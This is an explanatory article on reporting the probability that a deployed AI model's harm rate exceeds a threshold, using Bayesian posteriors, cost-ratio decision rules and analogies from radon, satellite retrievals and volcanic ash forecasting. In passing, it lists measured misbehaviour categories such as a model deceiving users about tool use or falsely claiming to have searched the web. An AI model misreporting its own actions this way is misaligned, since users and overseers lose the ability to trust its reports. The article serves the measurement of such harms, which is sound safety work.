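# Reporting the probability that a deployed AI model exceeds a harm threshold

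## Harm rates, thresholds and exceedance probabilities

An AI model that answers millions of requests will occasionally produce a harmful output, such as instructions for a violent act or a false claim to have searched the web. The harm rate is the share of uses in which a defined harm occurs. A developer or regulator can set a harm threshold, the level that the rate must not exceed, and must then judge from a limited number of observations whether a model's rate exceeds it.

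Testers estimate a model's harm rate by counting the harmful outputs in a sample, but many different rates could have produced the same count. Bayesian statistics represents this uncertainty as a probability distribution over the rate. The exceedance probability is the share of that distribution above the harm threshold. For example, a developer might report that, given the tests, there is an 8% probability that more than 5 in every 10,000 responses are harmful. How the developer should respond to that probability depends on how serious each kind of mistake would be.

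### Defining the harm rate

A harm rate must specify the harm, the unit of use, the period and the version of the system before it can be compared with a limit. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) specify all four for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Thinking in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They tracked 20 categories of misbehaviour, from harassment to deceiving the user about tool use, and measured each per assistant turn (one reply by the model) from day 7 to day 21 after release. They used ChatGPT conversations from users who let OpenAI use their data for model improvement, and excluded business accounts, API traffic and conversations with attached files. Another model, GPT-5 Thinking, labelled each reply. By this measure, 63.4 replies in 100,000 counted as harassment and 3.7 fell in the self-harm category. OpenAI says in *Predicting model behavior before release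 by simulating deployment* (2026) that it now uses such estimates alongside other checks in its safety reviews before release.

A model's harm rate can differ a good deal depending on whether it is measured per reply or per conversation. For example, a model might produce 2 harmful replies in 10,000, with ten replies in a typical conversation. If harmful replies occur independently, about 20 conversations in 10,000 contain at least one. If they cluster in a few conversations, the figure is lower. A model can therefore meet a limit of 5 in 10,000 per reply but exceed the same limit per conversation.

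A harm rate also depends on the period and the model version. Williams and colleagues found that misbehaviour rates often varied more within the life of one model than between that model and its successor, although changes to the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model) complicate the comparison. The version therefore has to include the system prompt and any filters around the model.

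The mix of uses also affects the harm rate. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) expresses a model's overall failure probability as a weighted average, $p_L = \sum_i W_i p_i$, where $p_i$ is the failure probability in one domain of use and $W_i$ is that domain's weight. Suppose medical questions make up a tenth of use, and the model fails on 11 in 10,000 of them and on 1 in 10,000 of all other requests. The overall failure rate is then 2 in 10,000. If medical questions grow to a fifth of use, the rate rises to 3 in 10,000, even though the model hasn't changed.

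### The harm threshold and the action cut-off

The harm threshold is a rate or some other level of harm. The action cut-off is the exceedance probability at which the decision changes, for example from release to restriction. Radon, a carcinogenic gas that seeps into houses, illustrates the difference. *Posterior distribution* (Gelman, 2002) uses a threshold of 4 picocuries per litre, the level above which the US government recommends that owners treat their houses. For a certain type of house in Pennsylvania, Gelman computes a probability of 0.31 that the level exceeds 4. Deciding whether 0.31 is high enough to justify paying a contractor requires an action cut-off, which the threshold does not determine.

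Writers use "threshold" for both a limit on a measured quantity and a cutoff on a probability, so the two are easy to confuse. Guth and Namjoo (2023) use it in *Bayesian questions with frequentist answers* for the safety guideline on the concentration of lead in drinking water. Elkan (2001) uses it in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* for the probability at which the best decision changes. "The model is below the 5% threshold" can thus mean that fewer than 5% of its outputs are harmful, or that there is less than a 5% chance that it exceeds some much stricter limit.

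A detection limit describes the sensitivity of an audit, not how much harm is acceptable. Williams and colleagues quote a detection limit of about 0.003%. They assumed that their audit would catch any new kind of misbehaviour that appeared at least ten times among roughly 700,000 sampled replies. A behaviour at roughly that rate (2.86 in 100,000) would appear about 20 times on average, and the probability of it appearing fewer than ten times is only 0.5%. With up to ten such behaviours, the chance of missing at least one is at most 5%.

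### From a count to a posterior

Bayesian inference combines a prior and a likelihood. The prior is the probability distribution over the unknown rate before accounting for the current data. The likelihood is the probability of those data for each possible value of the rate. Multiplying the two and rescaling so that the total probability is one gives the posterior, which is the distribution over the rate after accounting for the data.

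For counts of harmful outputs the calculation is short. Call the harm rate $\theta$, and suppose that testers find $k$ harmful outputs among $n$. If each output is harmful with the same probability, independently of the others, the count follows a binomial distribution, and the likelihood is proportional to

$$\theta^{k}(1-\theta)^{n-k}.$$

A convenient prior is the Beta distribution, whose density between 0 and 1 is proportional to $\theta^{a-1}(1-\theta)^{b-1}$ for positive numbers $a$ and $b$. Multiplying this density by the likelihood adds the exponents, so the posterior is also a Beta distribution, with parameters $a+k$ and $b+n-k$. One can think of $a$ and $b$ as the numbers of imaginary harmful and harmless outputs that the tester counted before starting.

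With a harm threshold $\tau$, the exceedance probability is the area under the posterior to the right of $\tau$:

$$P(\theta > \tau \mid k, n) = 1 - I_{\tau}(a+k,\; b+n-k).$$

Here $I_\tau$ is the regularised incomplete beta function, which standard statistical software can evaluate in one line of code. *Training Data Efficiency in Multimodal Process Reward Models* (2026) uses the same integral on the other side of the threshold to calculate the probability that a reasoning step with some observed successes is actually unreliable.

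Two priors are common among people who want to assume little about the rate in advance. The uniform prior, Beta(1, 1), treats every rate between 0 and 100% as equally plausible. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) use it for tests of language models in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*. The Jeffreys prior, Beta(1/2, 1/2), puts more weight near 0 and 100%. Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001) recommend intervals based on it for small samples in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*. Williams and colleagues wanted a prior that would keep their estimates above zero, and chose the Jeffreys prior because it adds half as many imaginary counts as the uniform prior.

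Statisticians call such priors "noninformative", which is slightly misleading here. Before any test, the uniform prior puts a probability of 99.95% on a harm rate above 5 in 10,000, and the Jeffreys prior puts 98.6% on it. Hardly anyone believes either figure about a commercial chatbot. The 10,000 test results overturn this heavy initial presumption against the model.

### Two harmful outputs in 10,000

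Suppose testers draw 10,000 outputs at random and find 2 harmful ones, and the harm threshold is 5 in 10,000. The point estimate, which is the observed share of harmful outputs, is 2 in 10,000, below the threshold.

Under the Jeffreys prior, the posterior is Beta(2.5, 9998.5), with 7.5% of it above the threshold. Its 90% credible interval, which holds the middle 90% of the posterior, runs from about 0.6 to 5.5 in 10,000. Under the uniform prior, the posterior is Beta(3, 9999), with 12.5% above the threshold and a 90% interval from about 0.8 to 6.3 in 10,000. The model therefore has about a one in thirteen to one in eight chance of exceeding the threshold, even though its observed rate is less than half the threshold.

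A larger sample with exactly the same observed rate gives a very different picture:

| Harmful outputs found | Exceedance probability, Jeffreys prior | Exceedance probability, uniform prior |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 5,000 | 17% | 29% |
| 2 in 10,000 | 7.5% | 12.5% |
| 4 in 20,000 | 1.8% | 2.9% |
| 20 in 100,000 | under 0.001% | under 0.001% |

The point estimate is 2 in 10,000 in every row. The amount of evidence behind it is what moves the exceedance probability, and the two priors draw together as the evidence grows. (They matter more when testers find no harmful outputs at all.)

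When nobody can defend one prior over another, an analyst can use several and report the range of results. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* applies this approach to a whole set of admissible priors and derives upper and lower bounds on the posterior. With the two priors above, the analyst would report "between 7.5% and 12.5%". Whether that spread is a problem depends on the decision.

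### The cost-ratio rule

The simplest decision is whether to release a model or restrict it. Let $p$ be the exceedance probability. Restricting a model whose harm rate is under the threshold is a false alarm, with loss $C_{\text{false alarm}}$, and releasing one whose rate is over it is a miss, with loss $C_{\text{miss}}$. Correct decisions have zero loss. Duke University's *Hypothesis Testing* (2012) calls this the generalised 0–1 loss.

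Restricting the model has an expected cost of $(1-p)\,C_{\text{false alarm}}$, since the restriction is a mistake only if the model was fine. Releasing it has an expected cost of $p\,C_{\text{miss}}$. The textbook page *Bayesian Hypothesis Testing* compares two products of just this form, a posterior probability times the cost of the corresponding error, and picks the smaller. Restriction is the cheaper course when $p\,C_{\text{miss}} > (1-p)\,C_{\text{false alarm}}$, or, after rearranging, when

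$$p > \frac{C_{\text{false alarm}}}{C_{\text{false alarm}} + C_{\text{miss}}}.$$

The right-hand side is the action cut-off. If a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, the cut-off is 50%. If a miss is 20 times as bad, it is 1/21, or about 4.8%. The exceedance probability in the example is above 4.8% under either prior, so the developer should restrict the model or test it further. The choice of prior would change the decision only if a miss were between about 7 and 12 times as bad as a false alarm. The developer would then restrict the model under the uniform prior and release it under the Jeffreys prior.

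It can make sense to restrict a model even when, on these numbers, it is about 90% likely to be within its limit. Elkan gives the example of a bank that refuses a large credit card payment, although the payment is most likely legitimate, because the loss would be large if it were fraudulent.

Elkan also warns against a bookkeeping error that a safety team could easily make. The cost table for a well-known German data set on bank loans lists a cost of 1 for refusing a good customer and 0 for refusing a bad one. But the bank's cash position after a refusal is the same in both cases, so the two entries should be equal. Similarly, restricting an AI model means losing its use whether or not the model was over its limit. Suppose that this loss is 1 and that the loss from releasing an over-limit model is 2. The expected losses from restricting and releasing are then 1 and $2p$, so the cut-off is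 50%. Someone who put the raw figures 1 and 2 into the formula would get 33%. The figure for a miss should be the extra loss from releasing an over-limit model instead of restricting it, which here is $2 - 1 = 1$.

A deeper objection is that the rule treats a model at 5.1 in 10,000 as badly as one at 50 in 10,000, and a model at 4.9 as no problem, although real harm does not jump at the threshold. For radon, Gelman thinks the posterior mean (the average over the whole distribution) is probably the most important summary, because it estimates total exposure. If harm is proportional to the number of bad outputs, the same reasoning applies to an AI model's harm rate, which has a posterior mean of 2.5 in 10,000 under the Jeffreys prior and 3 in 10,000 under the uniform prior. The exceedance probability is the right summary when crossing the threshold itself has consequences, such as when a law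 or a published commitment sets the limit. Losses are also seldom known as precisely as in this example, and some regulators prefer to add a safety margin, or guard band, around the limit.

### Point estimates, p-values and confidence bounds

Safety reports more often contain other statistics, which readers may mistake for exceedance probabilities. The point estimate is the harm rate that best fits the data, not the probability that the rate exceeds the threshold. As the table shows, it stays the same whether there is little evidence or a lot.

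A p-value is the probability of getting data at least as extreme as those observed if some hypothesis were true. If the model's harm rate were exactly at the threshold of 5 in 10,000, the probability of finding 2 or fewer harmful outputs among 10,000 would be 12.5%, so a tester using the customary 5% standard could not reject the hypothesis that the model is at or over the threshold. The tester could instead start from the presumption that the model is within its threshold, as Guth and Namjoo do with drinking water. The p-value would then be the probability of 2 or more harmful outputs, which is 96%, and the tester could not reject that hypothesis either. The data show neither that the model is safe nor that it is unsafe, so the outcome of the test depends on which of the two has to be proved. Neither p-value is the probability that the model exceeds its threshold.

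The first of these p-values almost equals the exceedance probability under the uniform prior, but this is a mathematical quirk. The area of Beta(3, 9999) above a rate $\tau$ equals the probability of at most 2 harmful outputs in 10,001 draws at that rate, and the p-value is the same probability for 10,000 draws. Under the Jeffreys prior, the exceedance probability falls to 7.5%, while the p-value does not change because it involves no prior.

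Guth and Namjoo also point out that the p-value uses only the fact that the result was "at least this extreme", even though the tester knows the exact count. If an analyst with the uniform prior learned only that there were 2 or fewer harmful outputs, the exceedance probability would be 5.7%. Learning that the count was exactly 2 rules out zero and one, which more than doubles that probability.

A confidence bound is a rate. For 2 harmful outputs in 10,000, the exact one-sided 95% upper bound is 6.3 in 10,000. The 95% means that if testers drew fresh samples many times and computed a bound from each, at least 95% of the bounds would lie above the true rate. Bowyer and colleagues contrast this with a 95% credible interval, which contains the true value with a posterior probability of 95%, and note that people often confuse the two. A developer who releases a model only when the upper bound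 is below the threshold would hold this one back. That policy is workable, but its 5% is a statistical convention that doesn't take into account how much worse it is to release a model above the threshold than to hold back one below it.

### Calibration and coverage

Coverage is how often a method's intervals contain the true value. It can fall well below the stated level, particularly for rare events. The 95% interval in most introductory textbooks is the observed share plus or minus about two standard errors. Brown and colleagues found that, when the true rate is 0.5%, this interval's coverage rises to 94.5% at a sample size of 591 and then falls to 79.2% at 592.

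In the worked example, the textbook 95% interval for an observed rate of 2 in 10,000 is −0.8 to 4.8 in 10,000. The lower end is impossible, and the upper end is just under the harm threshold. A team that relied on this interval would therefore clear the model, even though the calculations above give a 7.5% to 12.5% probability that it exceeds the threshold.

Bayesian intervals do better on the whole, but they can still fall short at very low rates. Bowyer and colleagues simulated tests with 100 questions and found that the nominal 95% textbook interval contained the true value 92.5% of the time, while Bayesian intervals came close to their target. But they drew the true values from a uniform distribution, the same prior that their Bayesian method assumes, and few of those values were near the tiny rates that matter for harm. Brown and colleagues used fixed true values and found that coverage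 of the Jeffreys interval, which is also Bayesian, dips when the true rate is near zero. With 10,000 outputs, one of the dips falls at a true rate just above 2.5 in 10,000, where the nominal 95% interval contains the true rate only about 90% of the time.

Stated probabilities are calibrated if they match how often the claims prove true. For example, about one in five of all claims given a probability of 20% should prove true. Williams and colleagues use "rate calibration" differently, to mean how close predicted rates are to the rates they later measured. A forecaster could do well on that measure without stating any probabilities.

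A single claim is not enough to tell whether a developer is calibrated. Suppose a developer reports a 7.5% probability that its model exceeds the threshold, releases the model, and later learns from a far larger sample that the true rate is 6 in 10,000, which is above the threshold. This doesn't show that the claim was wrong, because events with a probability of 7.5% should happen about once in 13 times. A true rate of 3 in 10,000, which is below the threshold, wouldn't show that the claim was right either, because that result would also be consistent with a claim of 1% or 30%.

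Even a fair number of claims provides little evidence of whether the stated probabilities are accurate. If 20 models each have a true exceedance probability of 7.5%, there is a 21% chance that none of them exceeds its threshold. If the true probability is 12.5%, the chance is still 7%. Seeing no exceedances in 20 releases is therefore weak evidence for 7.5% over 12.5%. The record will also omit the models with the highest exceedance probabilities, because a developer who follows the cost-ratio rule withholds them, so they never generate the public traffic that could show whether the warnings were right.

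## How environmental measurement uses posteriors in threshold decisions

Instruments rarely record the quantity to which a limit applies. For example, a satellite over an erupting volcano records infrared radiation, while aviation limits apply to the concentration of ash in the air. Environmental scientists infer the quantity they need from what the instrument records, a process called retrieval. A Bayesian retrieval gives a posterior for that quantity, from which they can calculate the probability that it exceeds the limit.

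A retrieval has five parts. The state, $x$, holds the unknown quantities, such as the ash concentration. The forward model, $f$, runs from cause to effect: given a state, it predicts what the instrument should record. The actual record, $y$, differs from that prediction by some noise, $\varepsilon$, so that

$$y = f(x) + \varepsilon.$$

The remaining two parts are the prior and the posterior, which Bayes' rule links as before: $\pi(x \mid y) \propto \pi(y \mid x)\,\pi(x)$.

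The same scheme applies to a count of harmful outputs. The state is a single number, the harm rate, and the binomial distribution is both the forward model and the noise model.

### Radon in one house

The radon example from Gelman is a simple retrieval with one unknown and one measurement. The house is in Chester County, Pennsylvania, and has a basement its owners sometimes use as a living area. A statistical model fitted to a national survey supplies the prior, which is lognormal (the logarithm of the radon level follows a normal distribution). The prior has a geometric mean of 2.74 picocuries per litre and a geometric standard deviation of 2.15, so about two thirds of the probability lies between 2.74 divided by 2.15 and 2.74 times 2.15, or between 1.3 and 5.9 picocuries per litre.

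The owner then measures 6.6. Measurements of this kind overstate the level that matters, the annual average in the living area, by a factor of 1.6, and they scatter with a geometric standard deviation of 1.8. The forward model therefore multiplies the true level by 1.6, and correcting for this turns the reading into 4.1. On the logarithmic scale, the centre of the posterior is an average of the prior and the corrected reading, each weighted by the inverse of its variance:

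$$\log m = \frac{\log 2.74/(\log 2.15)^2 + \log(6.6/1.6)/(\log 1.8)^2}{1/(\log 2.15)^2 + 1/(\log 1.8)^2}.$$

This gives a geometric mean $m$ of 3.54. The reading gets 63% of the weight because it is less uncertain than the prior. The geometric standard deviation falls to 1.59.

With $\Phi$ for the cumulative normal distribution, the exceedance probability for the threshold of 4 picocuries per litre is now

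$$P(R > 4) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\log 3.54 - \log 4}{\log 1.59}\right) \approx 0.40,$$

up from 0.31 before the measurement. The raw reading was 65% above the threshold, yet the house is still more likely to be below the threshold than above it. The posterior mean rises from 3.67 to 3.94, so an owner who compared only the mean with 4 would leave the house alone both before and after measuring. An owner who applied the cost-ratio rule and thought a missed treatment twice as bad as an unnecessary one would have an action cut-off of 33%, and the measurement would change that owner's decision.

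The bias correction affects the exceedance probability more than the measurement does here. The measurement moved the probability by 9 percentage points. Mistakenly omitting the correction factor of 1.6 from the forward model would have moved it by another 25 points, to about 65%.

A full decision analysis also has to determine which houses are worth measuring. *Analysis of Local Decisions Using Hierarchical Modeling* (Gelman, Krantz and colleagues, 1999) uses survey-based distributions of radon levels in houses across the United States to compare the costs and benefits of several strategies for measurement and treatment. Both the expected radon level and its uncertainty vary from place to place, so a good rule can direct measurement and treatment to the houses where they do the most good. The analysis also allows householders to differ in how much they would pay for a given reduction in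 risk. It estimates that the recommended rule, applied to every house in the country, would save as many lives as the official recommendations at about 40% less cost. This estimate comes from a model rather than a trial, but it gives some idea of how much money using the whole distribution can save.

### A retrieval with 434 unknowns

Satellite retrievals have the same five parts but far more unknowns. *Evaluating the Accuracy of Gaussian Approximations in VSWIR Imaging Spectroscopy Retrievals* (Leung, Thompson and colleagues, 2023) works through one for a planned NASA mission that will track ecosystems, coasts, snow and ice. The instrument records sunlight in hundreds of narrow wavelength bands. The state consists of 432 reflectances (the share of light the ground reflects at each wavelength), the amount of water vapour and the aerosol optical depth (how much particles in the air dim the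 light).

Physics supplies the forward model. At wavelength $i$, the predicted brightness is

$$f_i(x) = \frac{\phi_0}{\pi}\, e_{0,i}\left[\rho_i + \frac{t_i\, x_i}{1 - s_i\, x_i}\right].$$

Here $x_i$ is the reflectance of the ground, $e_{0,i}$ is the incoming sunlight, and $\phi_0$ is the cosine of the sun's angle from the vertical. The other terms describe how the air affects light. $\rho_i$ is the light the air scatters back before it reaches the ground, $t_i$ is how much light the air transmits, and $s_i$ is how much of the ground's reflected light the air sends back down. All three depend on the aerosol and water vapour. Leung and colleagues interpolate them from a table they computed in advance with MODTRAN, a program that simulates how radiation passes through the atmosphere.

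The noise model covers random fluctuations in the detector and its electronics, a 1% uncertainty in the instrument's calibration, and errors in the simulation of the atmosphere. For the prior on the ground, the researchers took more than 1,400 reflectance spectra from an existing library and sorted them statistically into eight kinds of terrain. Each retrieval uses the kind closest to a first guess. The priors on aerosol and water vapour are wide, so the measurement largely determines those two values.

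### Gaussian approximation and full sampling

Space agencies usually solve such problems with optimal estimation, which finds the single most probable state and then fits a Gaussian distribution around it. The most probable state is the one that minimises

$$c(x) = \tfrac12 (x-\mu)^{\top}\Gamma_{\text{pr}}^{-1}(x-\mu) + \tfrac12 (y-f(x))^{\top}\Gamma_{\text{obs}}^{-1}(y-f(x)).$$

The left-hand term penalises states far from the prior mean $\mu$, and the right-hand term penalises states whose predicted record is far from the actual one. The matrices $\Gamma_{\text{pr}}$ and $\Gamma_{\text{obs}}$ hold the variances and correlations of the prior and the noise. The covariance of the fitted Gaussian is

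$$\Gamma = \left(J^{\top}\Gamma_{\text{obs}}^{-1}J + \Gamma_{\text{pr}}^{-1}\right)^{-1},$$

where $J$ contains the slopes of the forward model at the most probable state. If the forward model were a straight line and the prior and noise were Gaussian, the result would be exact. Real forward models curve, so it is an approximation.

The slower alternative is Markov chain Monte Carlo, a random walk through the possible states that visits each region in proportion to its posterior probability. The share of visited states above the threshold estimates the exceedance probability. With 434 unknowns, an ordinary walk would take far too long. Earlier work on carbon dioxide and methane retrievals shortened the walk by confining it to a few dimensions where the data are informative, but this discards some of the posterior. Leung and colleagues instead alternate between the two atmospheric values and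 the reflectances, because the forward model is almost linear in the reflectances once the atmosphere is fixed. Two million steps take hours, while optimal estimation takes seconds.

They ran both methods on four scenes that an aircraft had recorded over the campus of NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory. The best estimates of reflectance agreed well, differing by less than 6% at every wavelength, but the uncertainties did not agree as well. In three scenes the total variance differed by 29% to 51%, with optimal estimation giving the larger uncertainty, mostly at short wavelengths. In the fourth scene, a car park, the total variance differed by only 6%, but the methods disagreed more than in any other scene on one measure of the whole covariance matrix, so total variance alone can mislead. In a scene with a building, optimal estimation assigned almost half of its probability to a negative amount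 of aerosol, which is physically impossible.

A harm rate can't be negative either, and the same approximation is inaccurate for the example of 2 harmful outputs in 10,000. Under the Jeffreys prior, the exact probability that the rate exceeds a threshold of 5 in 10,000 is 7.5%. A Gaussian fitted at the peak of that posterior is centred at 1.5 in 10,000, with a standard deviation of 1.2 in 10,000. It puts 11% of the probability below zero and only 0.2% above the threshold. A developer that restricts models when the exceedance probability is above 4.8% would therefore release this model by mistake if it used the Gaussian. Fitting the Gaussian to the logarithm of the rate avoids negative values but overestimates the exceedance probability at 14%.

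The scale matters because a symmetric error on one scale becomes asymmetric on another. Povey and Grainger (2015), in *Known and unknown unknowns*, give an example from cloud measurement. Random errors in measured radiance are symmetric, but the resulting errors in cloud-top temperature are not, and converting temperature into pressure distorts them further.

Software can compute the exact answer for a simple count immediately, so no approximation is needed. The choice between a fast approximation and full sampling arises when an analysis has many unknowns, such as a harm rate for each domain of use and an error rate for each grader. Leung and colleagues suggest running the full sampler occasionally to check the fast method and correct it where necessary, which seems sensible for harm rates too. However, sampling removes only the approximation error, so the posterior will still be wrong if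 the prior, the noise model or the forward model is wrong.

### Volcanic ash and the choice of action

Volcanic ash can stop a jet engine in flight or, at lower concentrations, raise maintenance costs. A common way to turn satellite data into an ash warning is to label each pixel with its most probable state. Western, Watson and Francis (2017), in *Using Decision Theory to Classify Volcanic Ash Hazards*, point out that a pixel containing a mixture then gets the label of its strongest signal, even if something else in it is more dangerous. Western, Rougier and Watson (2018), in *Decision theory‐based detection of atmospheric natural hazards from satellite imagery*, instead choose the label with the lowest expected loss. Their only observation is the difference in brightness temperature between two channels of a satellite sensor. They tried the method on the eruptions of Eyjafjallajökull in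 Iceland in 2010 and Puyehue-Cordón Caulle in Chile in 2011, and found that it could distinguish ash from desert dust, a frequent cause of false alarms. They conclude that it "appears to work well", and tests on two eruptions could not support a much stronger claim.

*Can Decision Theory Help End-Users Take the Appropriate Action in an Emergency?* (Harvey, Western and colleagues, 2022) applied the idea to forecasts for the 2019 eruption of Raikoke, a Russian island volcano. It used 1,000 simulations of the ash cloud, varying nine uncertain inputs such as plume height and eruption duration. At one point over the North Pacific, 48% of the simulations had less than 200 micrograms of ash per cubic metre, 14.2% had 200 to 2,000 (low), and 32% had more than 4,000 (high), leaving about 6% in the medium range.

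An airline can fly as normal, load extra fuel and check the engines on arrival, reroute the flight, or cancel it. Harvey and colleagues made up three tables of losses for these actions. One treats every wrong action as equally bad. A symmetric table gives the same loss to too much caution as to too little. In the skewed table, flying as normal into a high concentration costs ten times as much as cancelling a flight for no reason. Summed over the four ash states, the expected losses are:

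| Action | All errors equal | Symmetric losses | Skewed losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fly as normal | **0.52** | 7.7 | 7.7 |
| Extra fuel and engine checks | 0.86 | **5.9** | 3.7 |
| Reroute | 0.94 | 7.1 | 2.2 |
| Cancel | 0.68 | 11.3 | **1.1** |

The lowest figure in each column, in bold, marks the best action, so three airlines with the same forecast should each take a different action. Across the whole cloud, some precaution was warranted over 1.7 million square kilometres with equal losses and 5.6 million with skewed losses.

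In the column with equal losses, the chosen action always matches the most probable state, which depends on how the categories are divided. "No ash" is the most probable of the four states, at 48%. If the three ash categories were merged, the same simulations would make "ash" the most probable state, at 52%. Choosing by expected loss avoids this problem as long as the losses describe the real consequences of each action.

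A single exceedance probability is not enough to choose among four possible actions. The probability of more than 4,000 micrograms is 32% in every column, but extra fuel is the recommended action under the symmetric table partly because of the probabilities of the other states. A developer who can add a filter, limit access or withdraw a model, rather than only release or restrict it, also needs the probabilities of several levels of harm.

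The loss tables were hypothetical. The method also treats each point on the map separately, although a flight crosses many of them. Harvey and colleagues mention a proposal to judge the total dose of ash along a whole route instead. They knew of no weather service that used decision theory operationally.

### Exceedance probabilities in operational services

Weather services have since begun to publish the probabilities and leave airlines to weigh the losses. Nine Volcanic Ash Advisory Centres (VAACs) cover the world's airspace. According to the Met Office's *Clearing the air*, the London and Toulouse centres were to start issuing quantitative ash forecasts on 27 November 2025 under international aviation rules, and the other seven a year later. The London centre, which the Met Office runs, forecasts the probability that the ash concentration will reach each of four thresholds: 0.2, 2, 5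 and 10 milligrams per cubic metre. The Met Office estimates that a repeat of the 2010 Eyjafjallajökull eruption would cause half as much disruption with the new service.

The Met Office's *Quantitative Volcanic Ash (QVA) Forecasts* explains that a probability of 50% means half of the weather scenarios lead to a concentration above the threshold. VAAC Toulouse's *Quantitative Volcanic Ash (QVA)* labels its maps "relative frequency", which is perhaps the more careful term. The share of scenarios equals the exceedance probability only if the scenarios are equally plausible and cover every source of uncertainty. If they differ in the weather but share one estimate of the plume's height, an error in that estimate can make them all wrong in the same way. *Quantitative Volcanic Ash Forecasting for Aviation* similarly says that a "full" probabilistic forecast would also have to represent uncertainty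 in the eruption itself, the dispersion model and the observations of ash.

The number of scenarios also limits the forecast. The Met Office's global weather ensemble has 18 members, according to Harvey and colleagues, so the share of scenarios that exceed the threshold can only change in steps of nearly 6 percentage points. If each scenario had an independent 10% chance of exceeding the threshold, there would be about a 15% chance that none did, and the map would then show 0%.

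Some published scores look like probabilities but have a different meaning. The European Union's flood monitoring service maps floods from satellite radar and gives each pixel a "likelihood" between 0 and 100. *Estimating ensemble likelihoods for the Sentinel-1 based Global Flood Monitoring product* (Krullikowski, Chow and colleagues, 2023) describes how the service averages the scores of three algorithms. One score is a Bayesian posterior probability. Another is either the probability that the pixel is water or the probability that it has changed since the last image, whichever is smaller. The third is an average of ratings of the pixel's radar brightness, the slope of the ground and the size of the patch of water.

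The service maps a pixel as flooded if the average is 50 or more. If the software then discards a flooded patch because it is too small, it sets the score of those pixels to 49. Krullikowski and colleagues call the average a "heuristic indication of overall confidence", and it should be read that way. Unless someone has checked, we can't assume that seven in ten pixels with a score of 70 are under water. If the score were a true probability, a cut-off of 50 would imply that missing a flood is no worse than a false alarm, and few people who live on a flood plain would accept that.

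### Checking stated uncertainties against other instruments

A posterior describes uncertainty correctly only if the real errors are about as large as it implies. To test this, scientists compare the retrieval with another measurement of the same quantity, often from an instrument on the ground. Povey and Grainger say this validation should show both that the data agree with independent results and that the predicted uncertainties describe the actual distribution of the errors. A high correlation with ground stations doesn't establish that the predicted uncertainties are correct.

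A simple test is to divide each difference by its expected size. For a satellite value $x_s$ with stated uncertainty $\sigma_s$ and a ground value $x_g$ with uncertainty $\sigma_g$, this gives

$$z = \frac{x_s - x_g}{\sqrt{\sigma_s^2 + \sigma_g^2}}.$$

If the errors are Gaussian and independent and the stated uncertainties are right, about 68% of the $z$ values lie between −1 and 1. If the real standard deviation is twice the stated one, only 38% do. Understating the uncertainty this much can severely affect a threshold decision. For a retrieval two stated standard deviations below a limit, the exceedance probability would be calculated as 2.3% when it is really 16%.

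Povey and Grainger give good reasons to expect stated uncertainties to be too small. Standard methods handle errors of known size, such as electronic noise. Other errors have a known cause but can't be quantified, such as those from cloud-screening software, and others come from variation too fine for the instrument to resolve. These last two kinds dominate in retrievals where the data leave much undetermined, but analysts often omit them from the stated uncertainty because they can't quantify them with confidence.

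To show how large an error assumptions can cause, Povey and Grainger imagine estimating the volume of an aluminium bucket from its mass. The analyst knows the density and thickness of the metal but has to assume the bucket's shape and height. At a height of 12 centimetres, a cylinder, a hemisphere and a cone give similar volumes over a range of masses. At 24 centimetres, a bucket of 0.32 kilograms could hold anything from 0.10 to 11 litres, and weighing it more precisely would hardly narrow that range.

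One way to show how much results depend on the model is to publish several versions of the data, each using a different plausible model. A threshold decision then has several exceedance probabilities instead of one. If all of them are on the same side of the action cut-off, the choice among them doesn't affect the decision. The spread still doesn't account for mistakes that all the models share.

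Ground measurements also have limits. Povey and Grainger insist that neither of two data sets is "the truth", even if one is much more precise. Two instruments may also measure slightly different things under the same name. A satellite radiometer detects radiation from some depth inside a cloud, so its "cloud-top height" is an average over that depth. The stress of launch may also shift an instrument's calibration after its laboratory tests, so operators recalibrate it by pointing it at something stable, such as a patch of the Libyan desert or the moon.

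Validation is least informative about extreme events, which are often the ones that matter for a limit. Many aerosol retrievals treat any very thick layer as cloud and discard it, but dust and volcanic ash can be just as thick. Discarding them removes the worst episodes from the record and makes the long-term average too low. The remaining data could agree closely with ground stations, but that agreement would provide no information about the missing episodes.

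### What carries over to AI models

The structure of a retrieval applies directly to testing an AI model. A grader that labels outputs as harmful is an instrument, and its errors belong in the forward model, like the factor of 1.6 for radon. If a grader wrongly flags 1 in 10,000 harmless outputs, then on average one of the 2 outputs flagged as harmful among 10,000 is a false positive.

Each Bayesian retrieval from satellite data contains a contribution from its prior, and Povey and Grainger note that averaging many retrievals counts that contribution many times unless the analyst removes it first. Suppose a safety team splits 10,000 outputs into 100 batches of 100, computes a posterior mean for each batch with the Jeffreys prior, and averages the results. The prior adds half an imaginary harmful output to each batch, or 50 in all. With 2 real harmful outputs, the average is 51 in 10,000,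 about ten times the threshold in the example. Analysing all the outputs together gives 2.5 in 10,000.

Povey and Grainger's advice to define the measured quantity carefully also applies to harm rates. Their example is the thickness of paper, which can be measured at one point on a sheet, across the whole sheet, or for all the sheets from a supplier. Each is a legitimate quantity, but the uncertainty grows with the scope. A harm rate on a fixed set of test prompts is like the thickness at one point. Regulators mostly want to know the harm rate across the model's deployment, which is like the thickness of all the supplier's sheets.

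AI developers have an easier task in one respect, because they can repeat a measurement under identical conditions, which satellites cannot do because the atmosphere changes within minutes or hours. A developer can send the same prompt to the same version of a model thousands of times and store every output for someone else to grade.

The forward model is harder to establish for language models than for satellites. Radiative transfer theory predicts what a satellite should record over a given surface, and laboratory experiments can check the theory. No comparable theory predicts a language model's test results from its harm rate among users. Analysts usually assume that the harm rate in testing equals the rate among users, or estimate the relation between the two from earlier models, which may differ from the new one in ways that affect this relation.

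AI evaluation also has few independent instruments. A ground station and a satellite work on different principles, so they are unlikely to share all their errors. But the rates that Williams and colleagues measured for GPT-5.4 Thinking depend on labels from GPT-5 Thinking, another model from the same company. If two such graders overlook the same kind of harm, they will agree, and the $z$ values will look acceptable despite the shared error. Human reviewers provide a more independent check, but they are slow and expensive, and for a harm that occurs a few times in 10,000 outputs, they would have to read many harmless outputs to find each harmful one.

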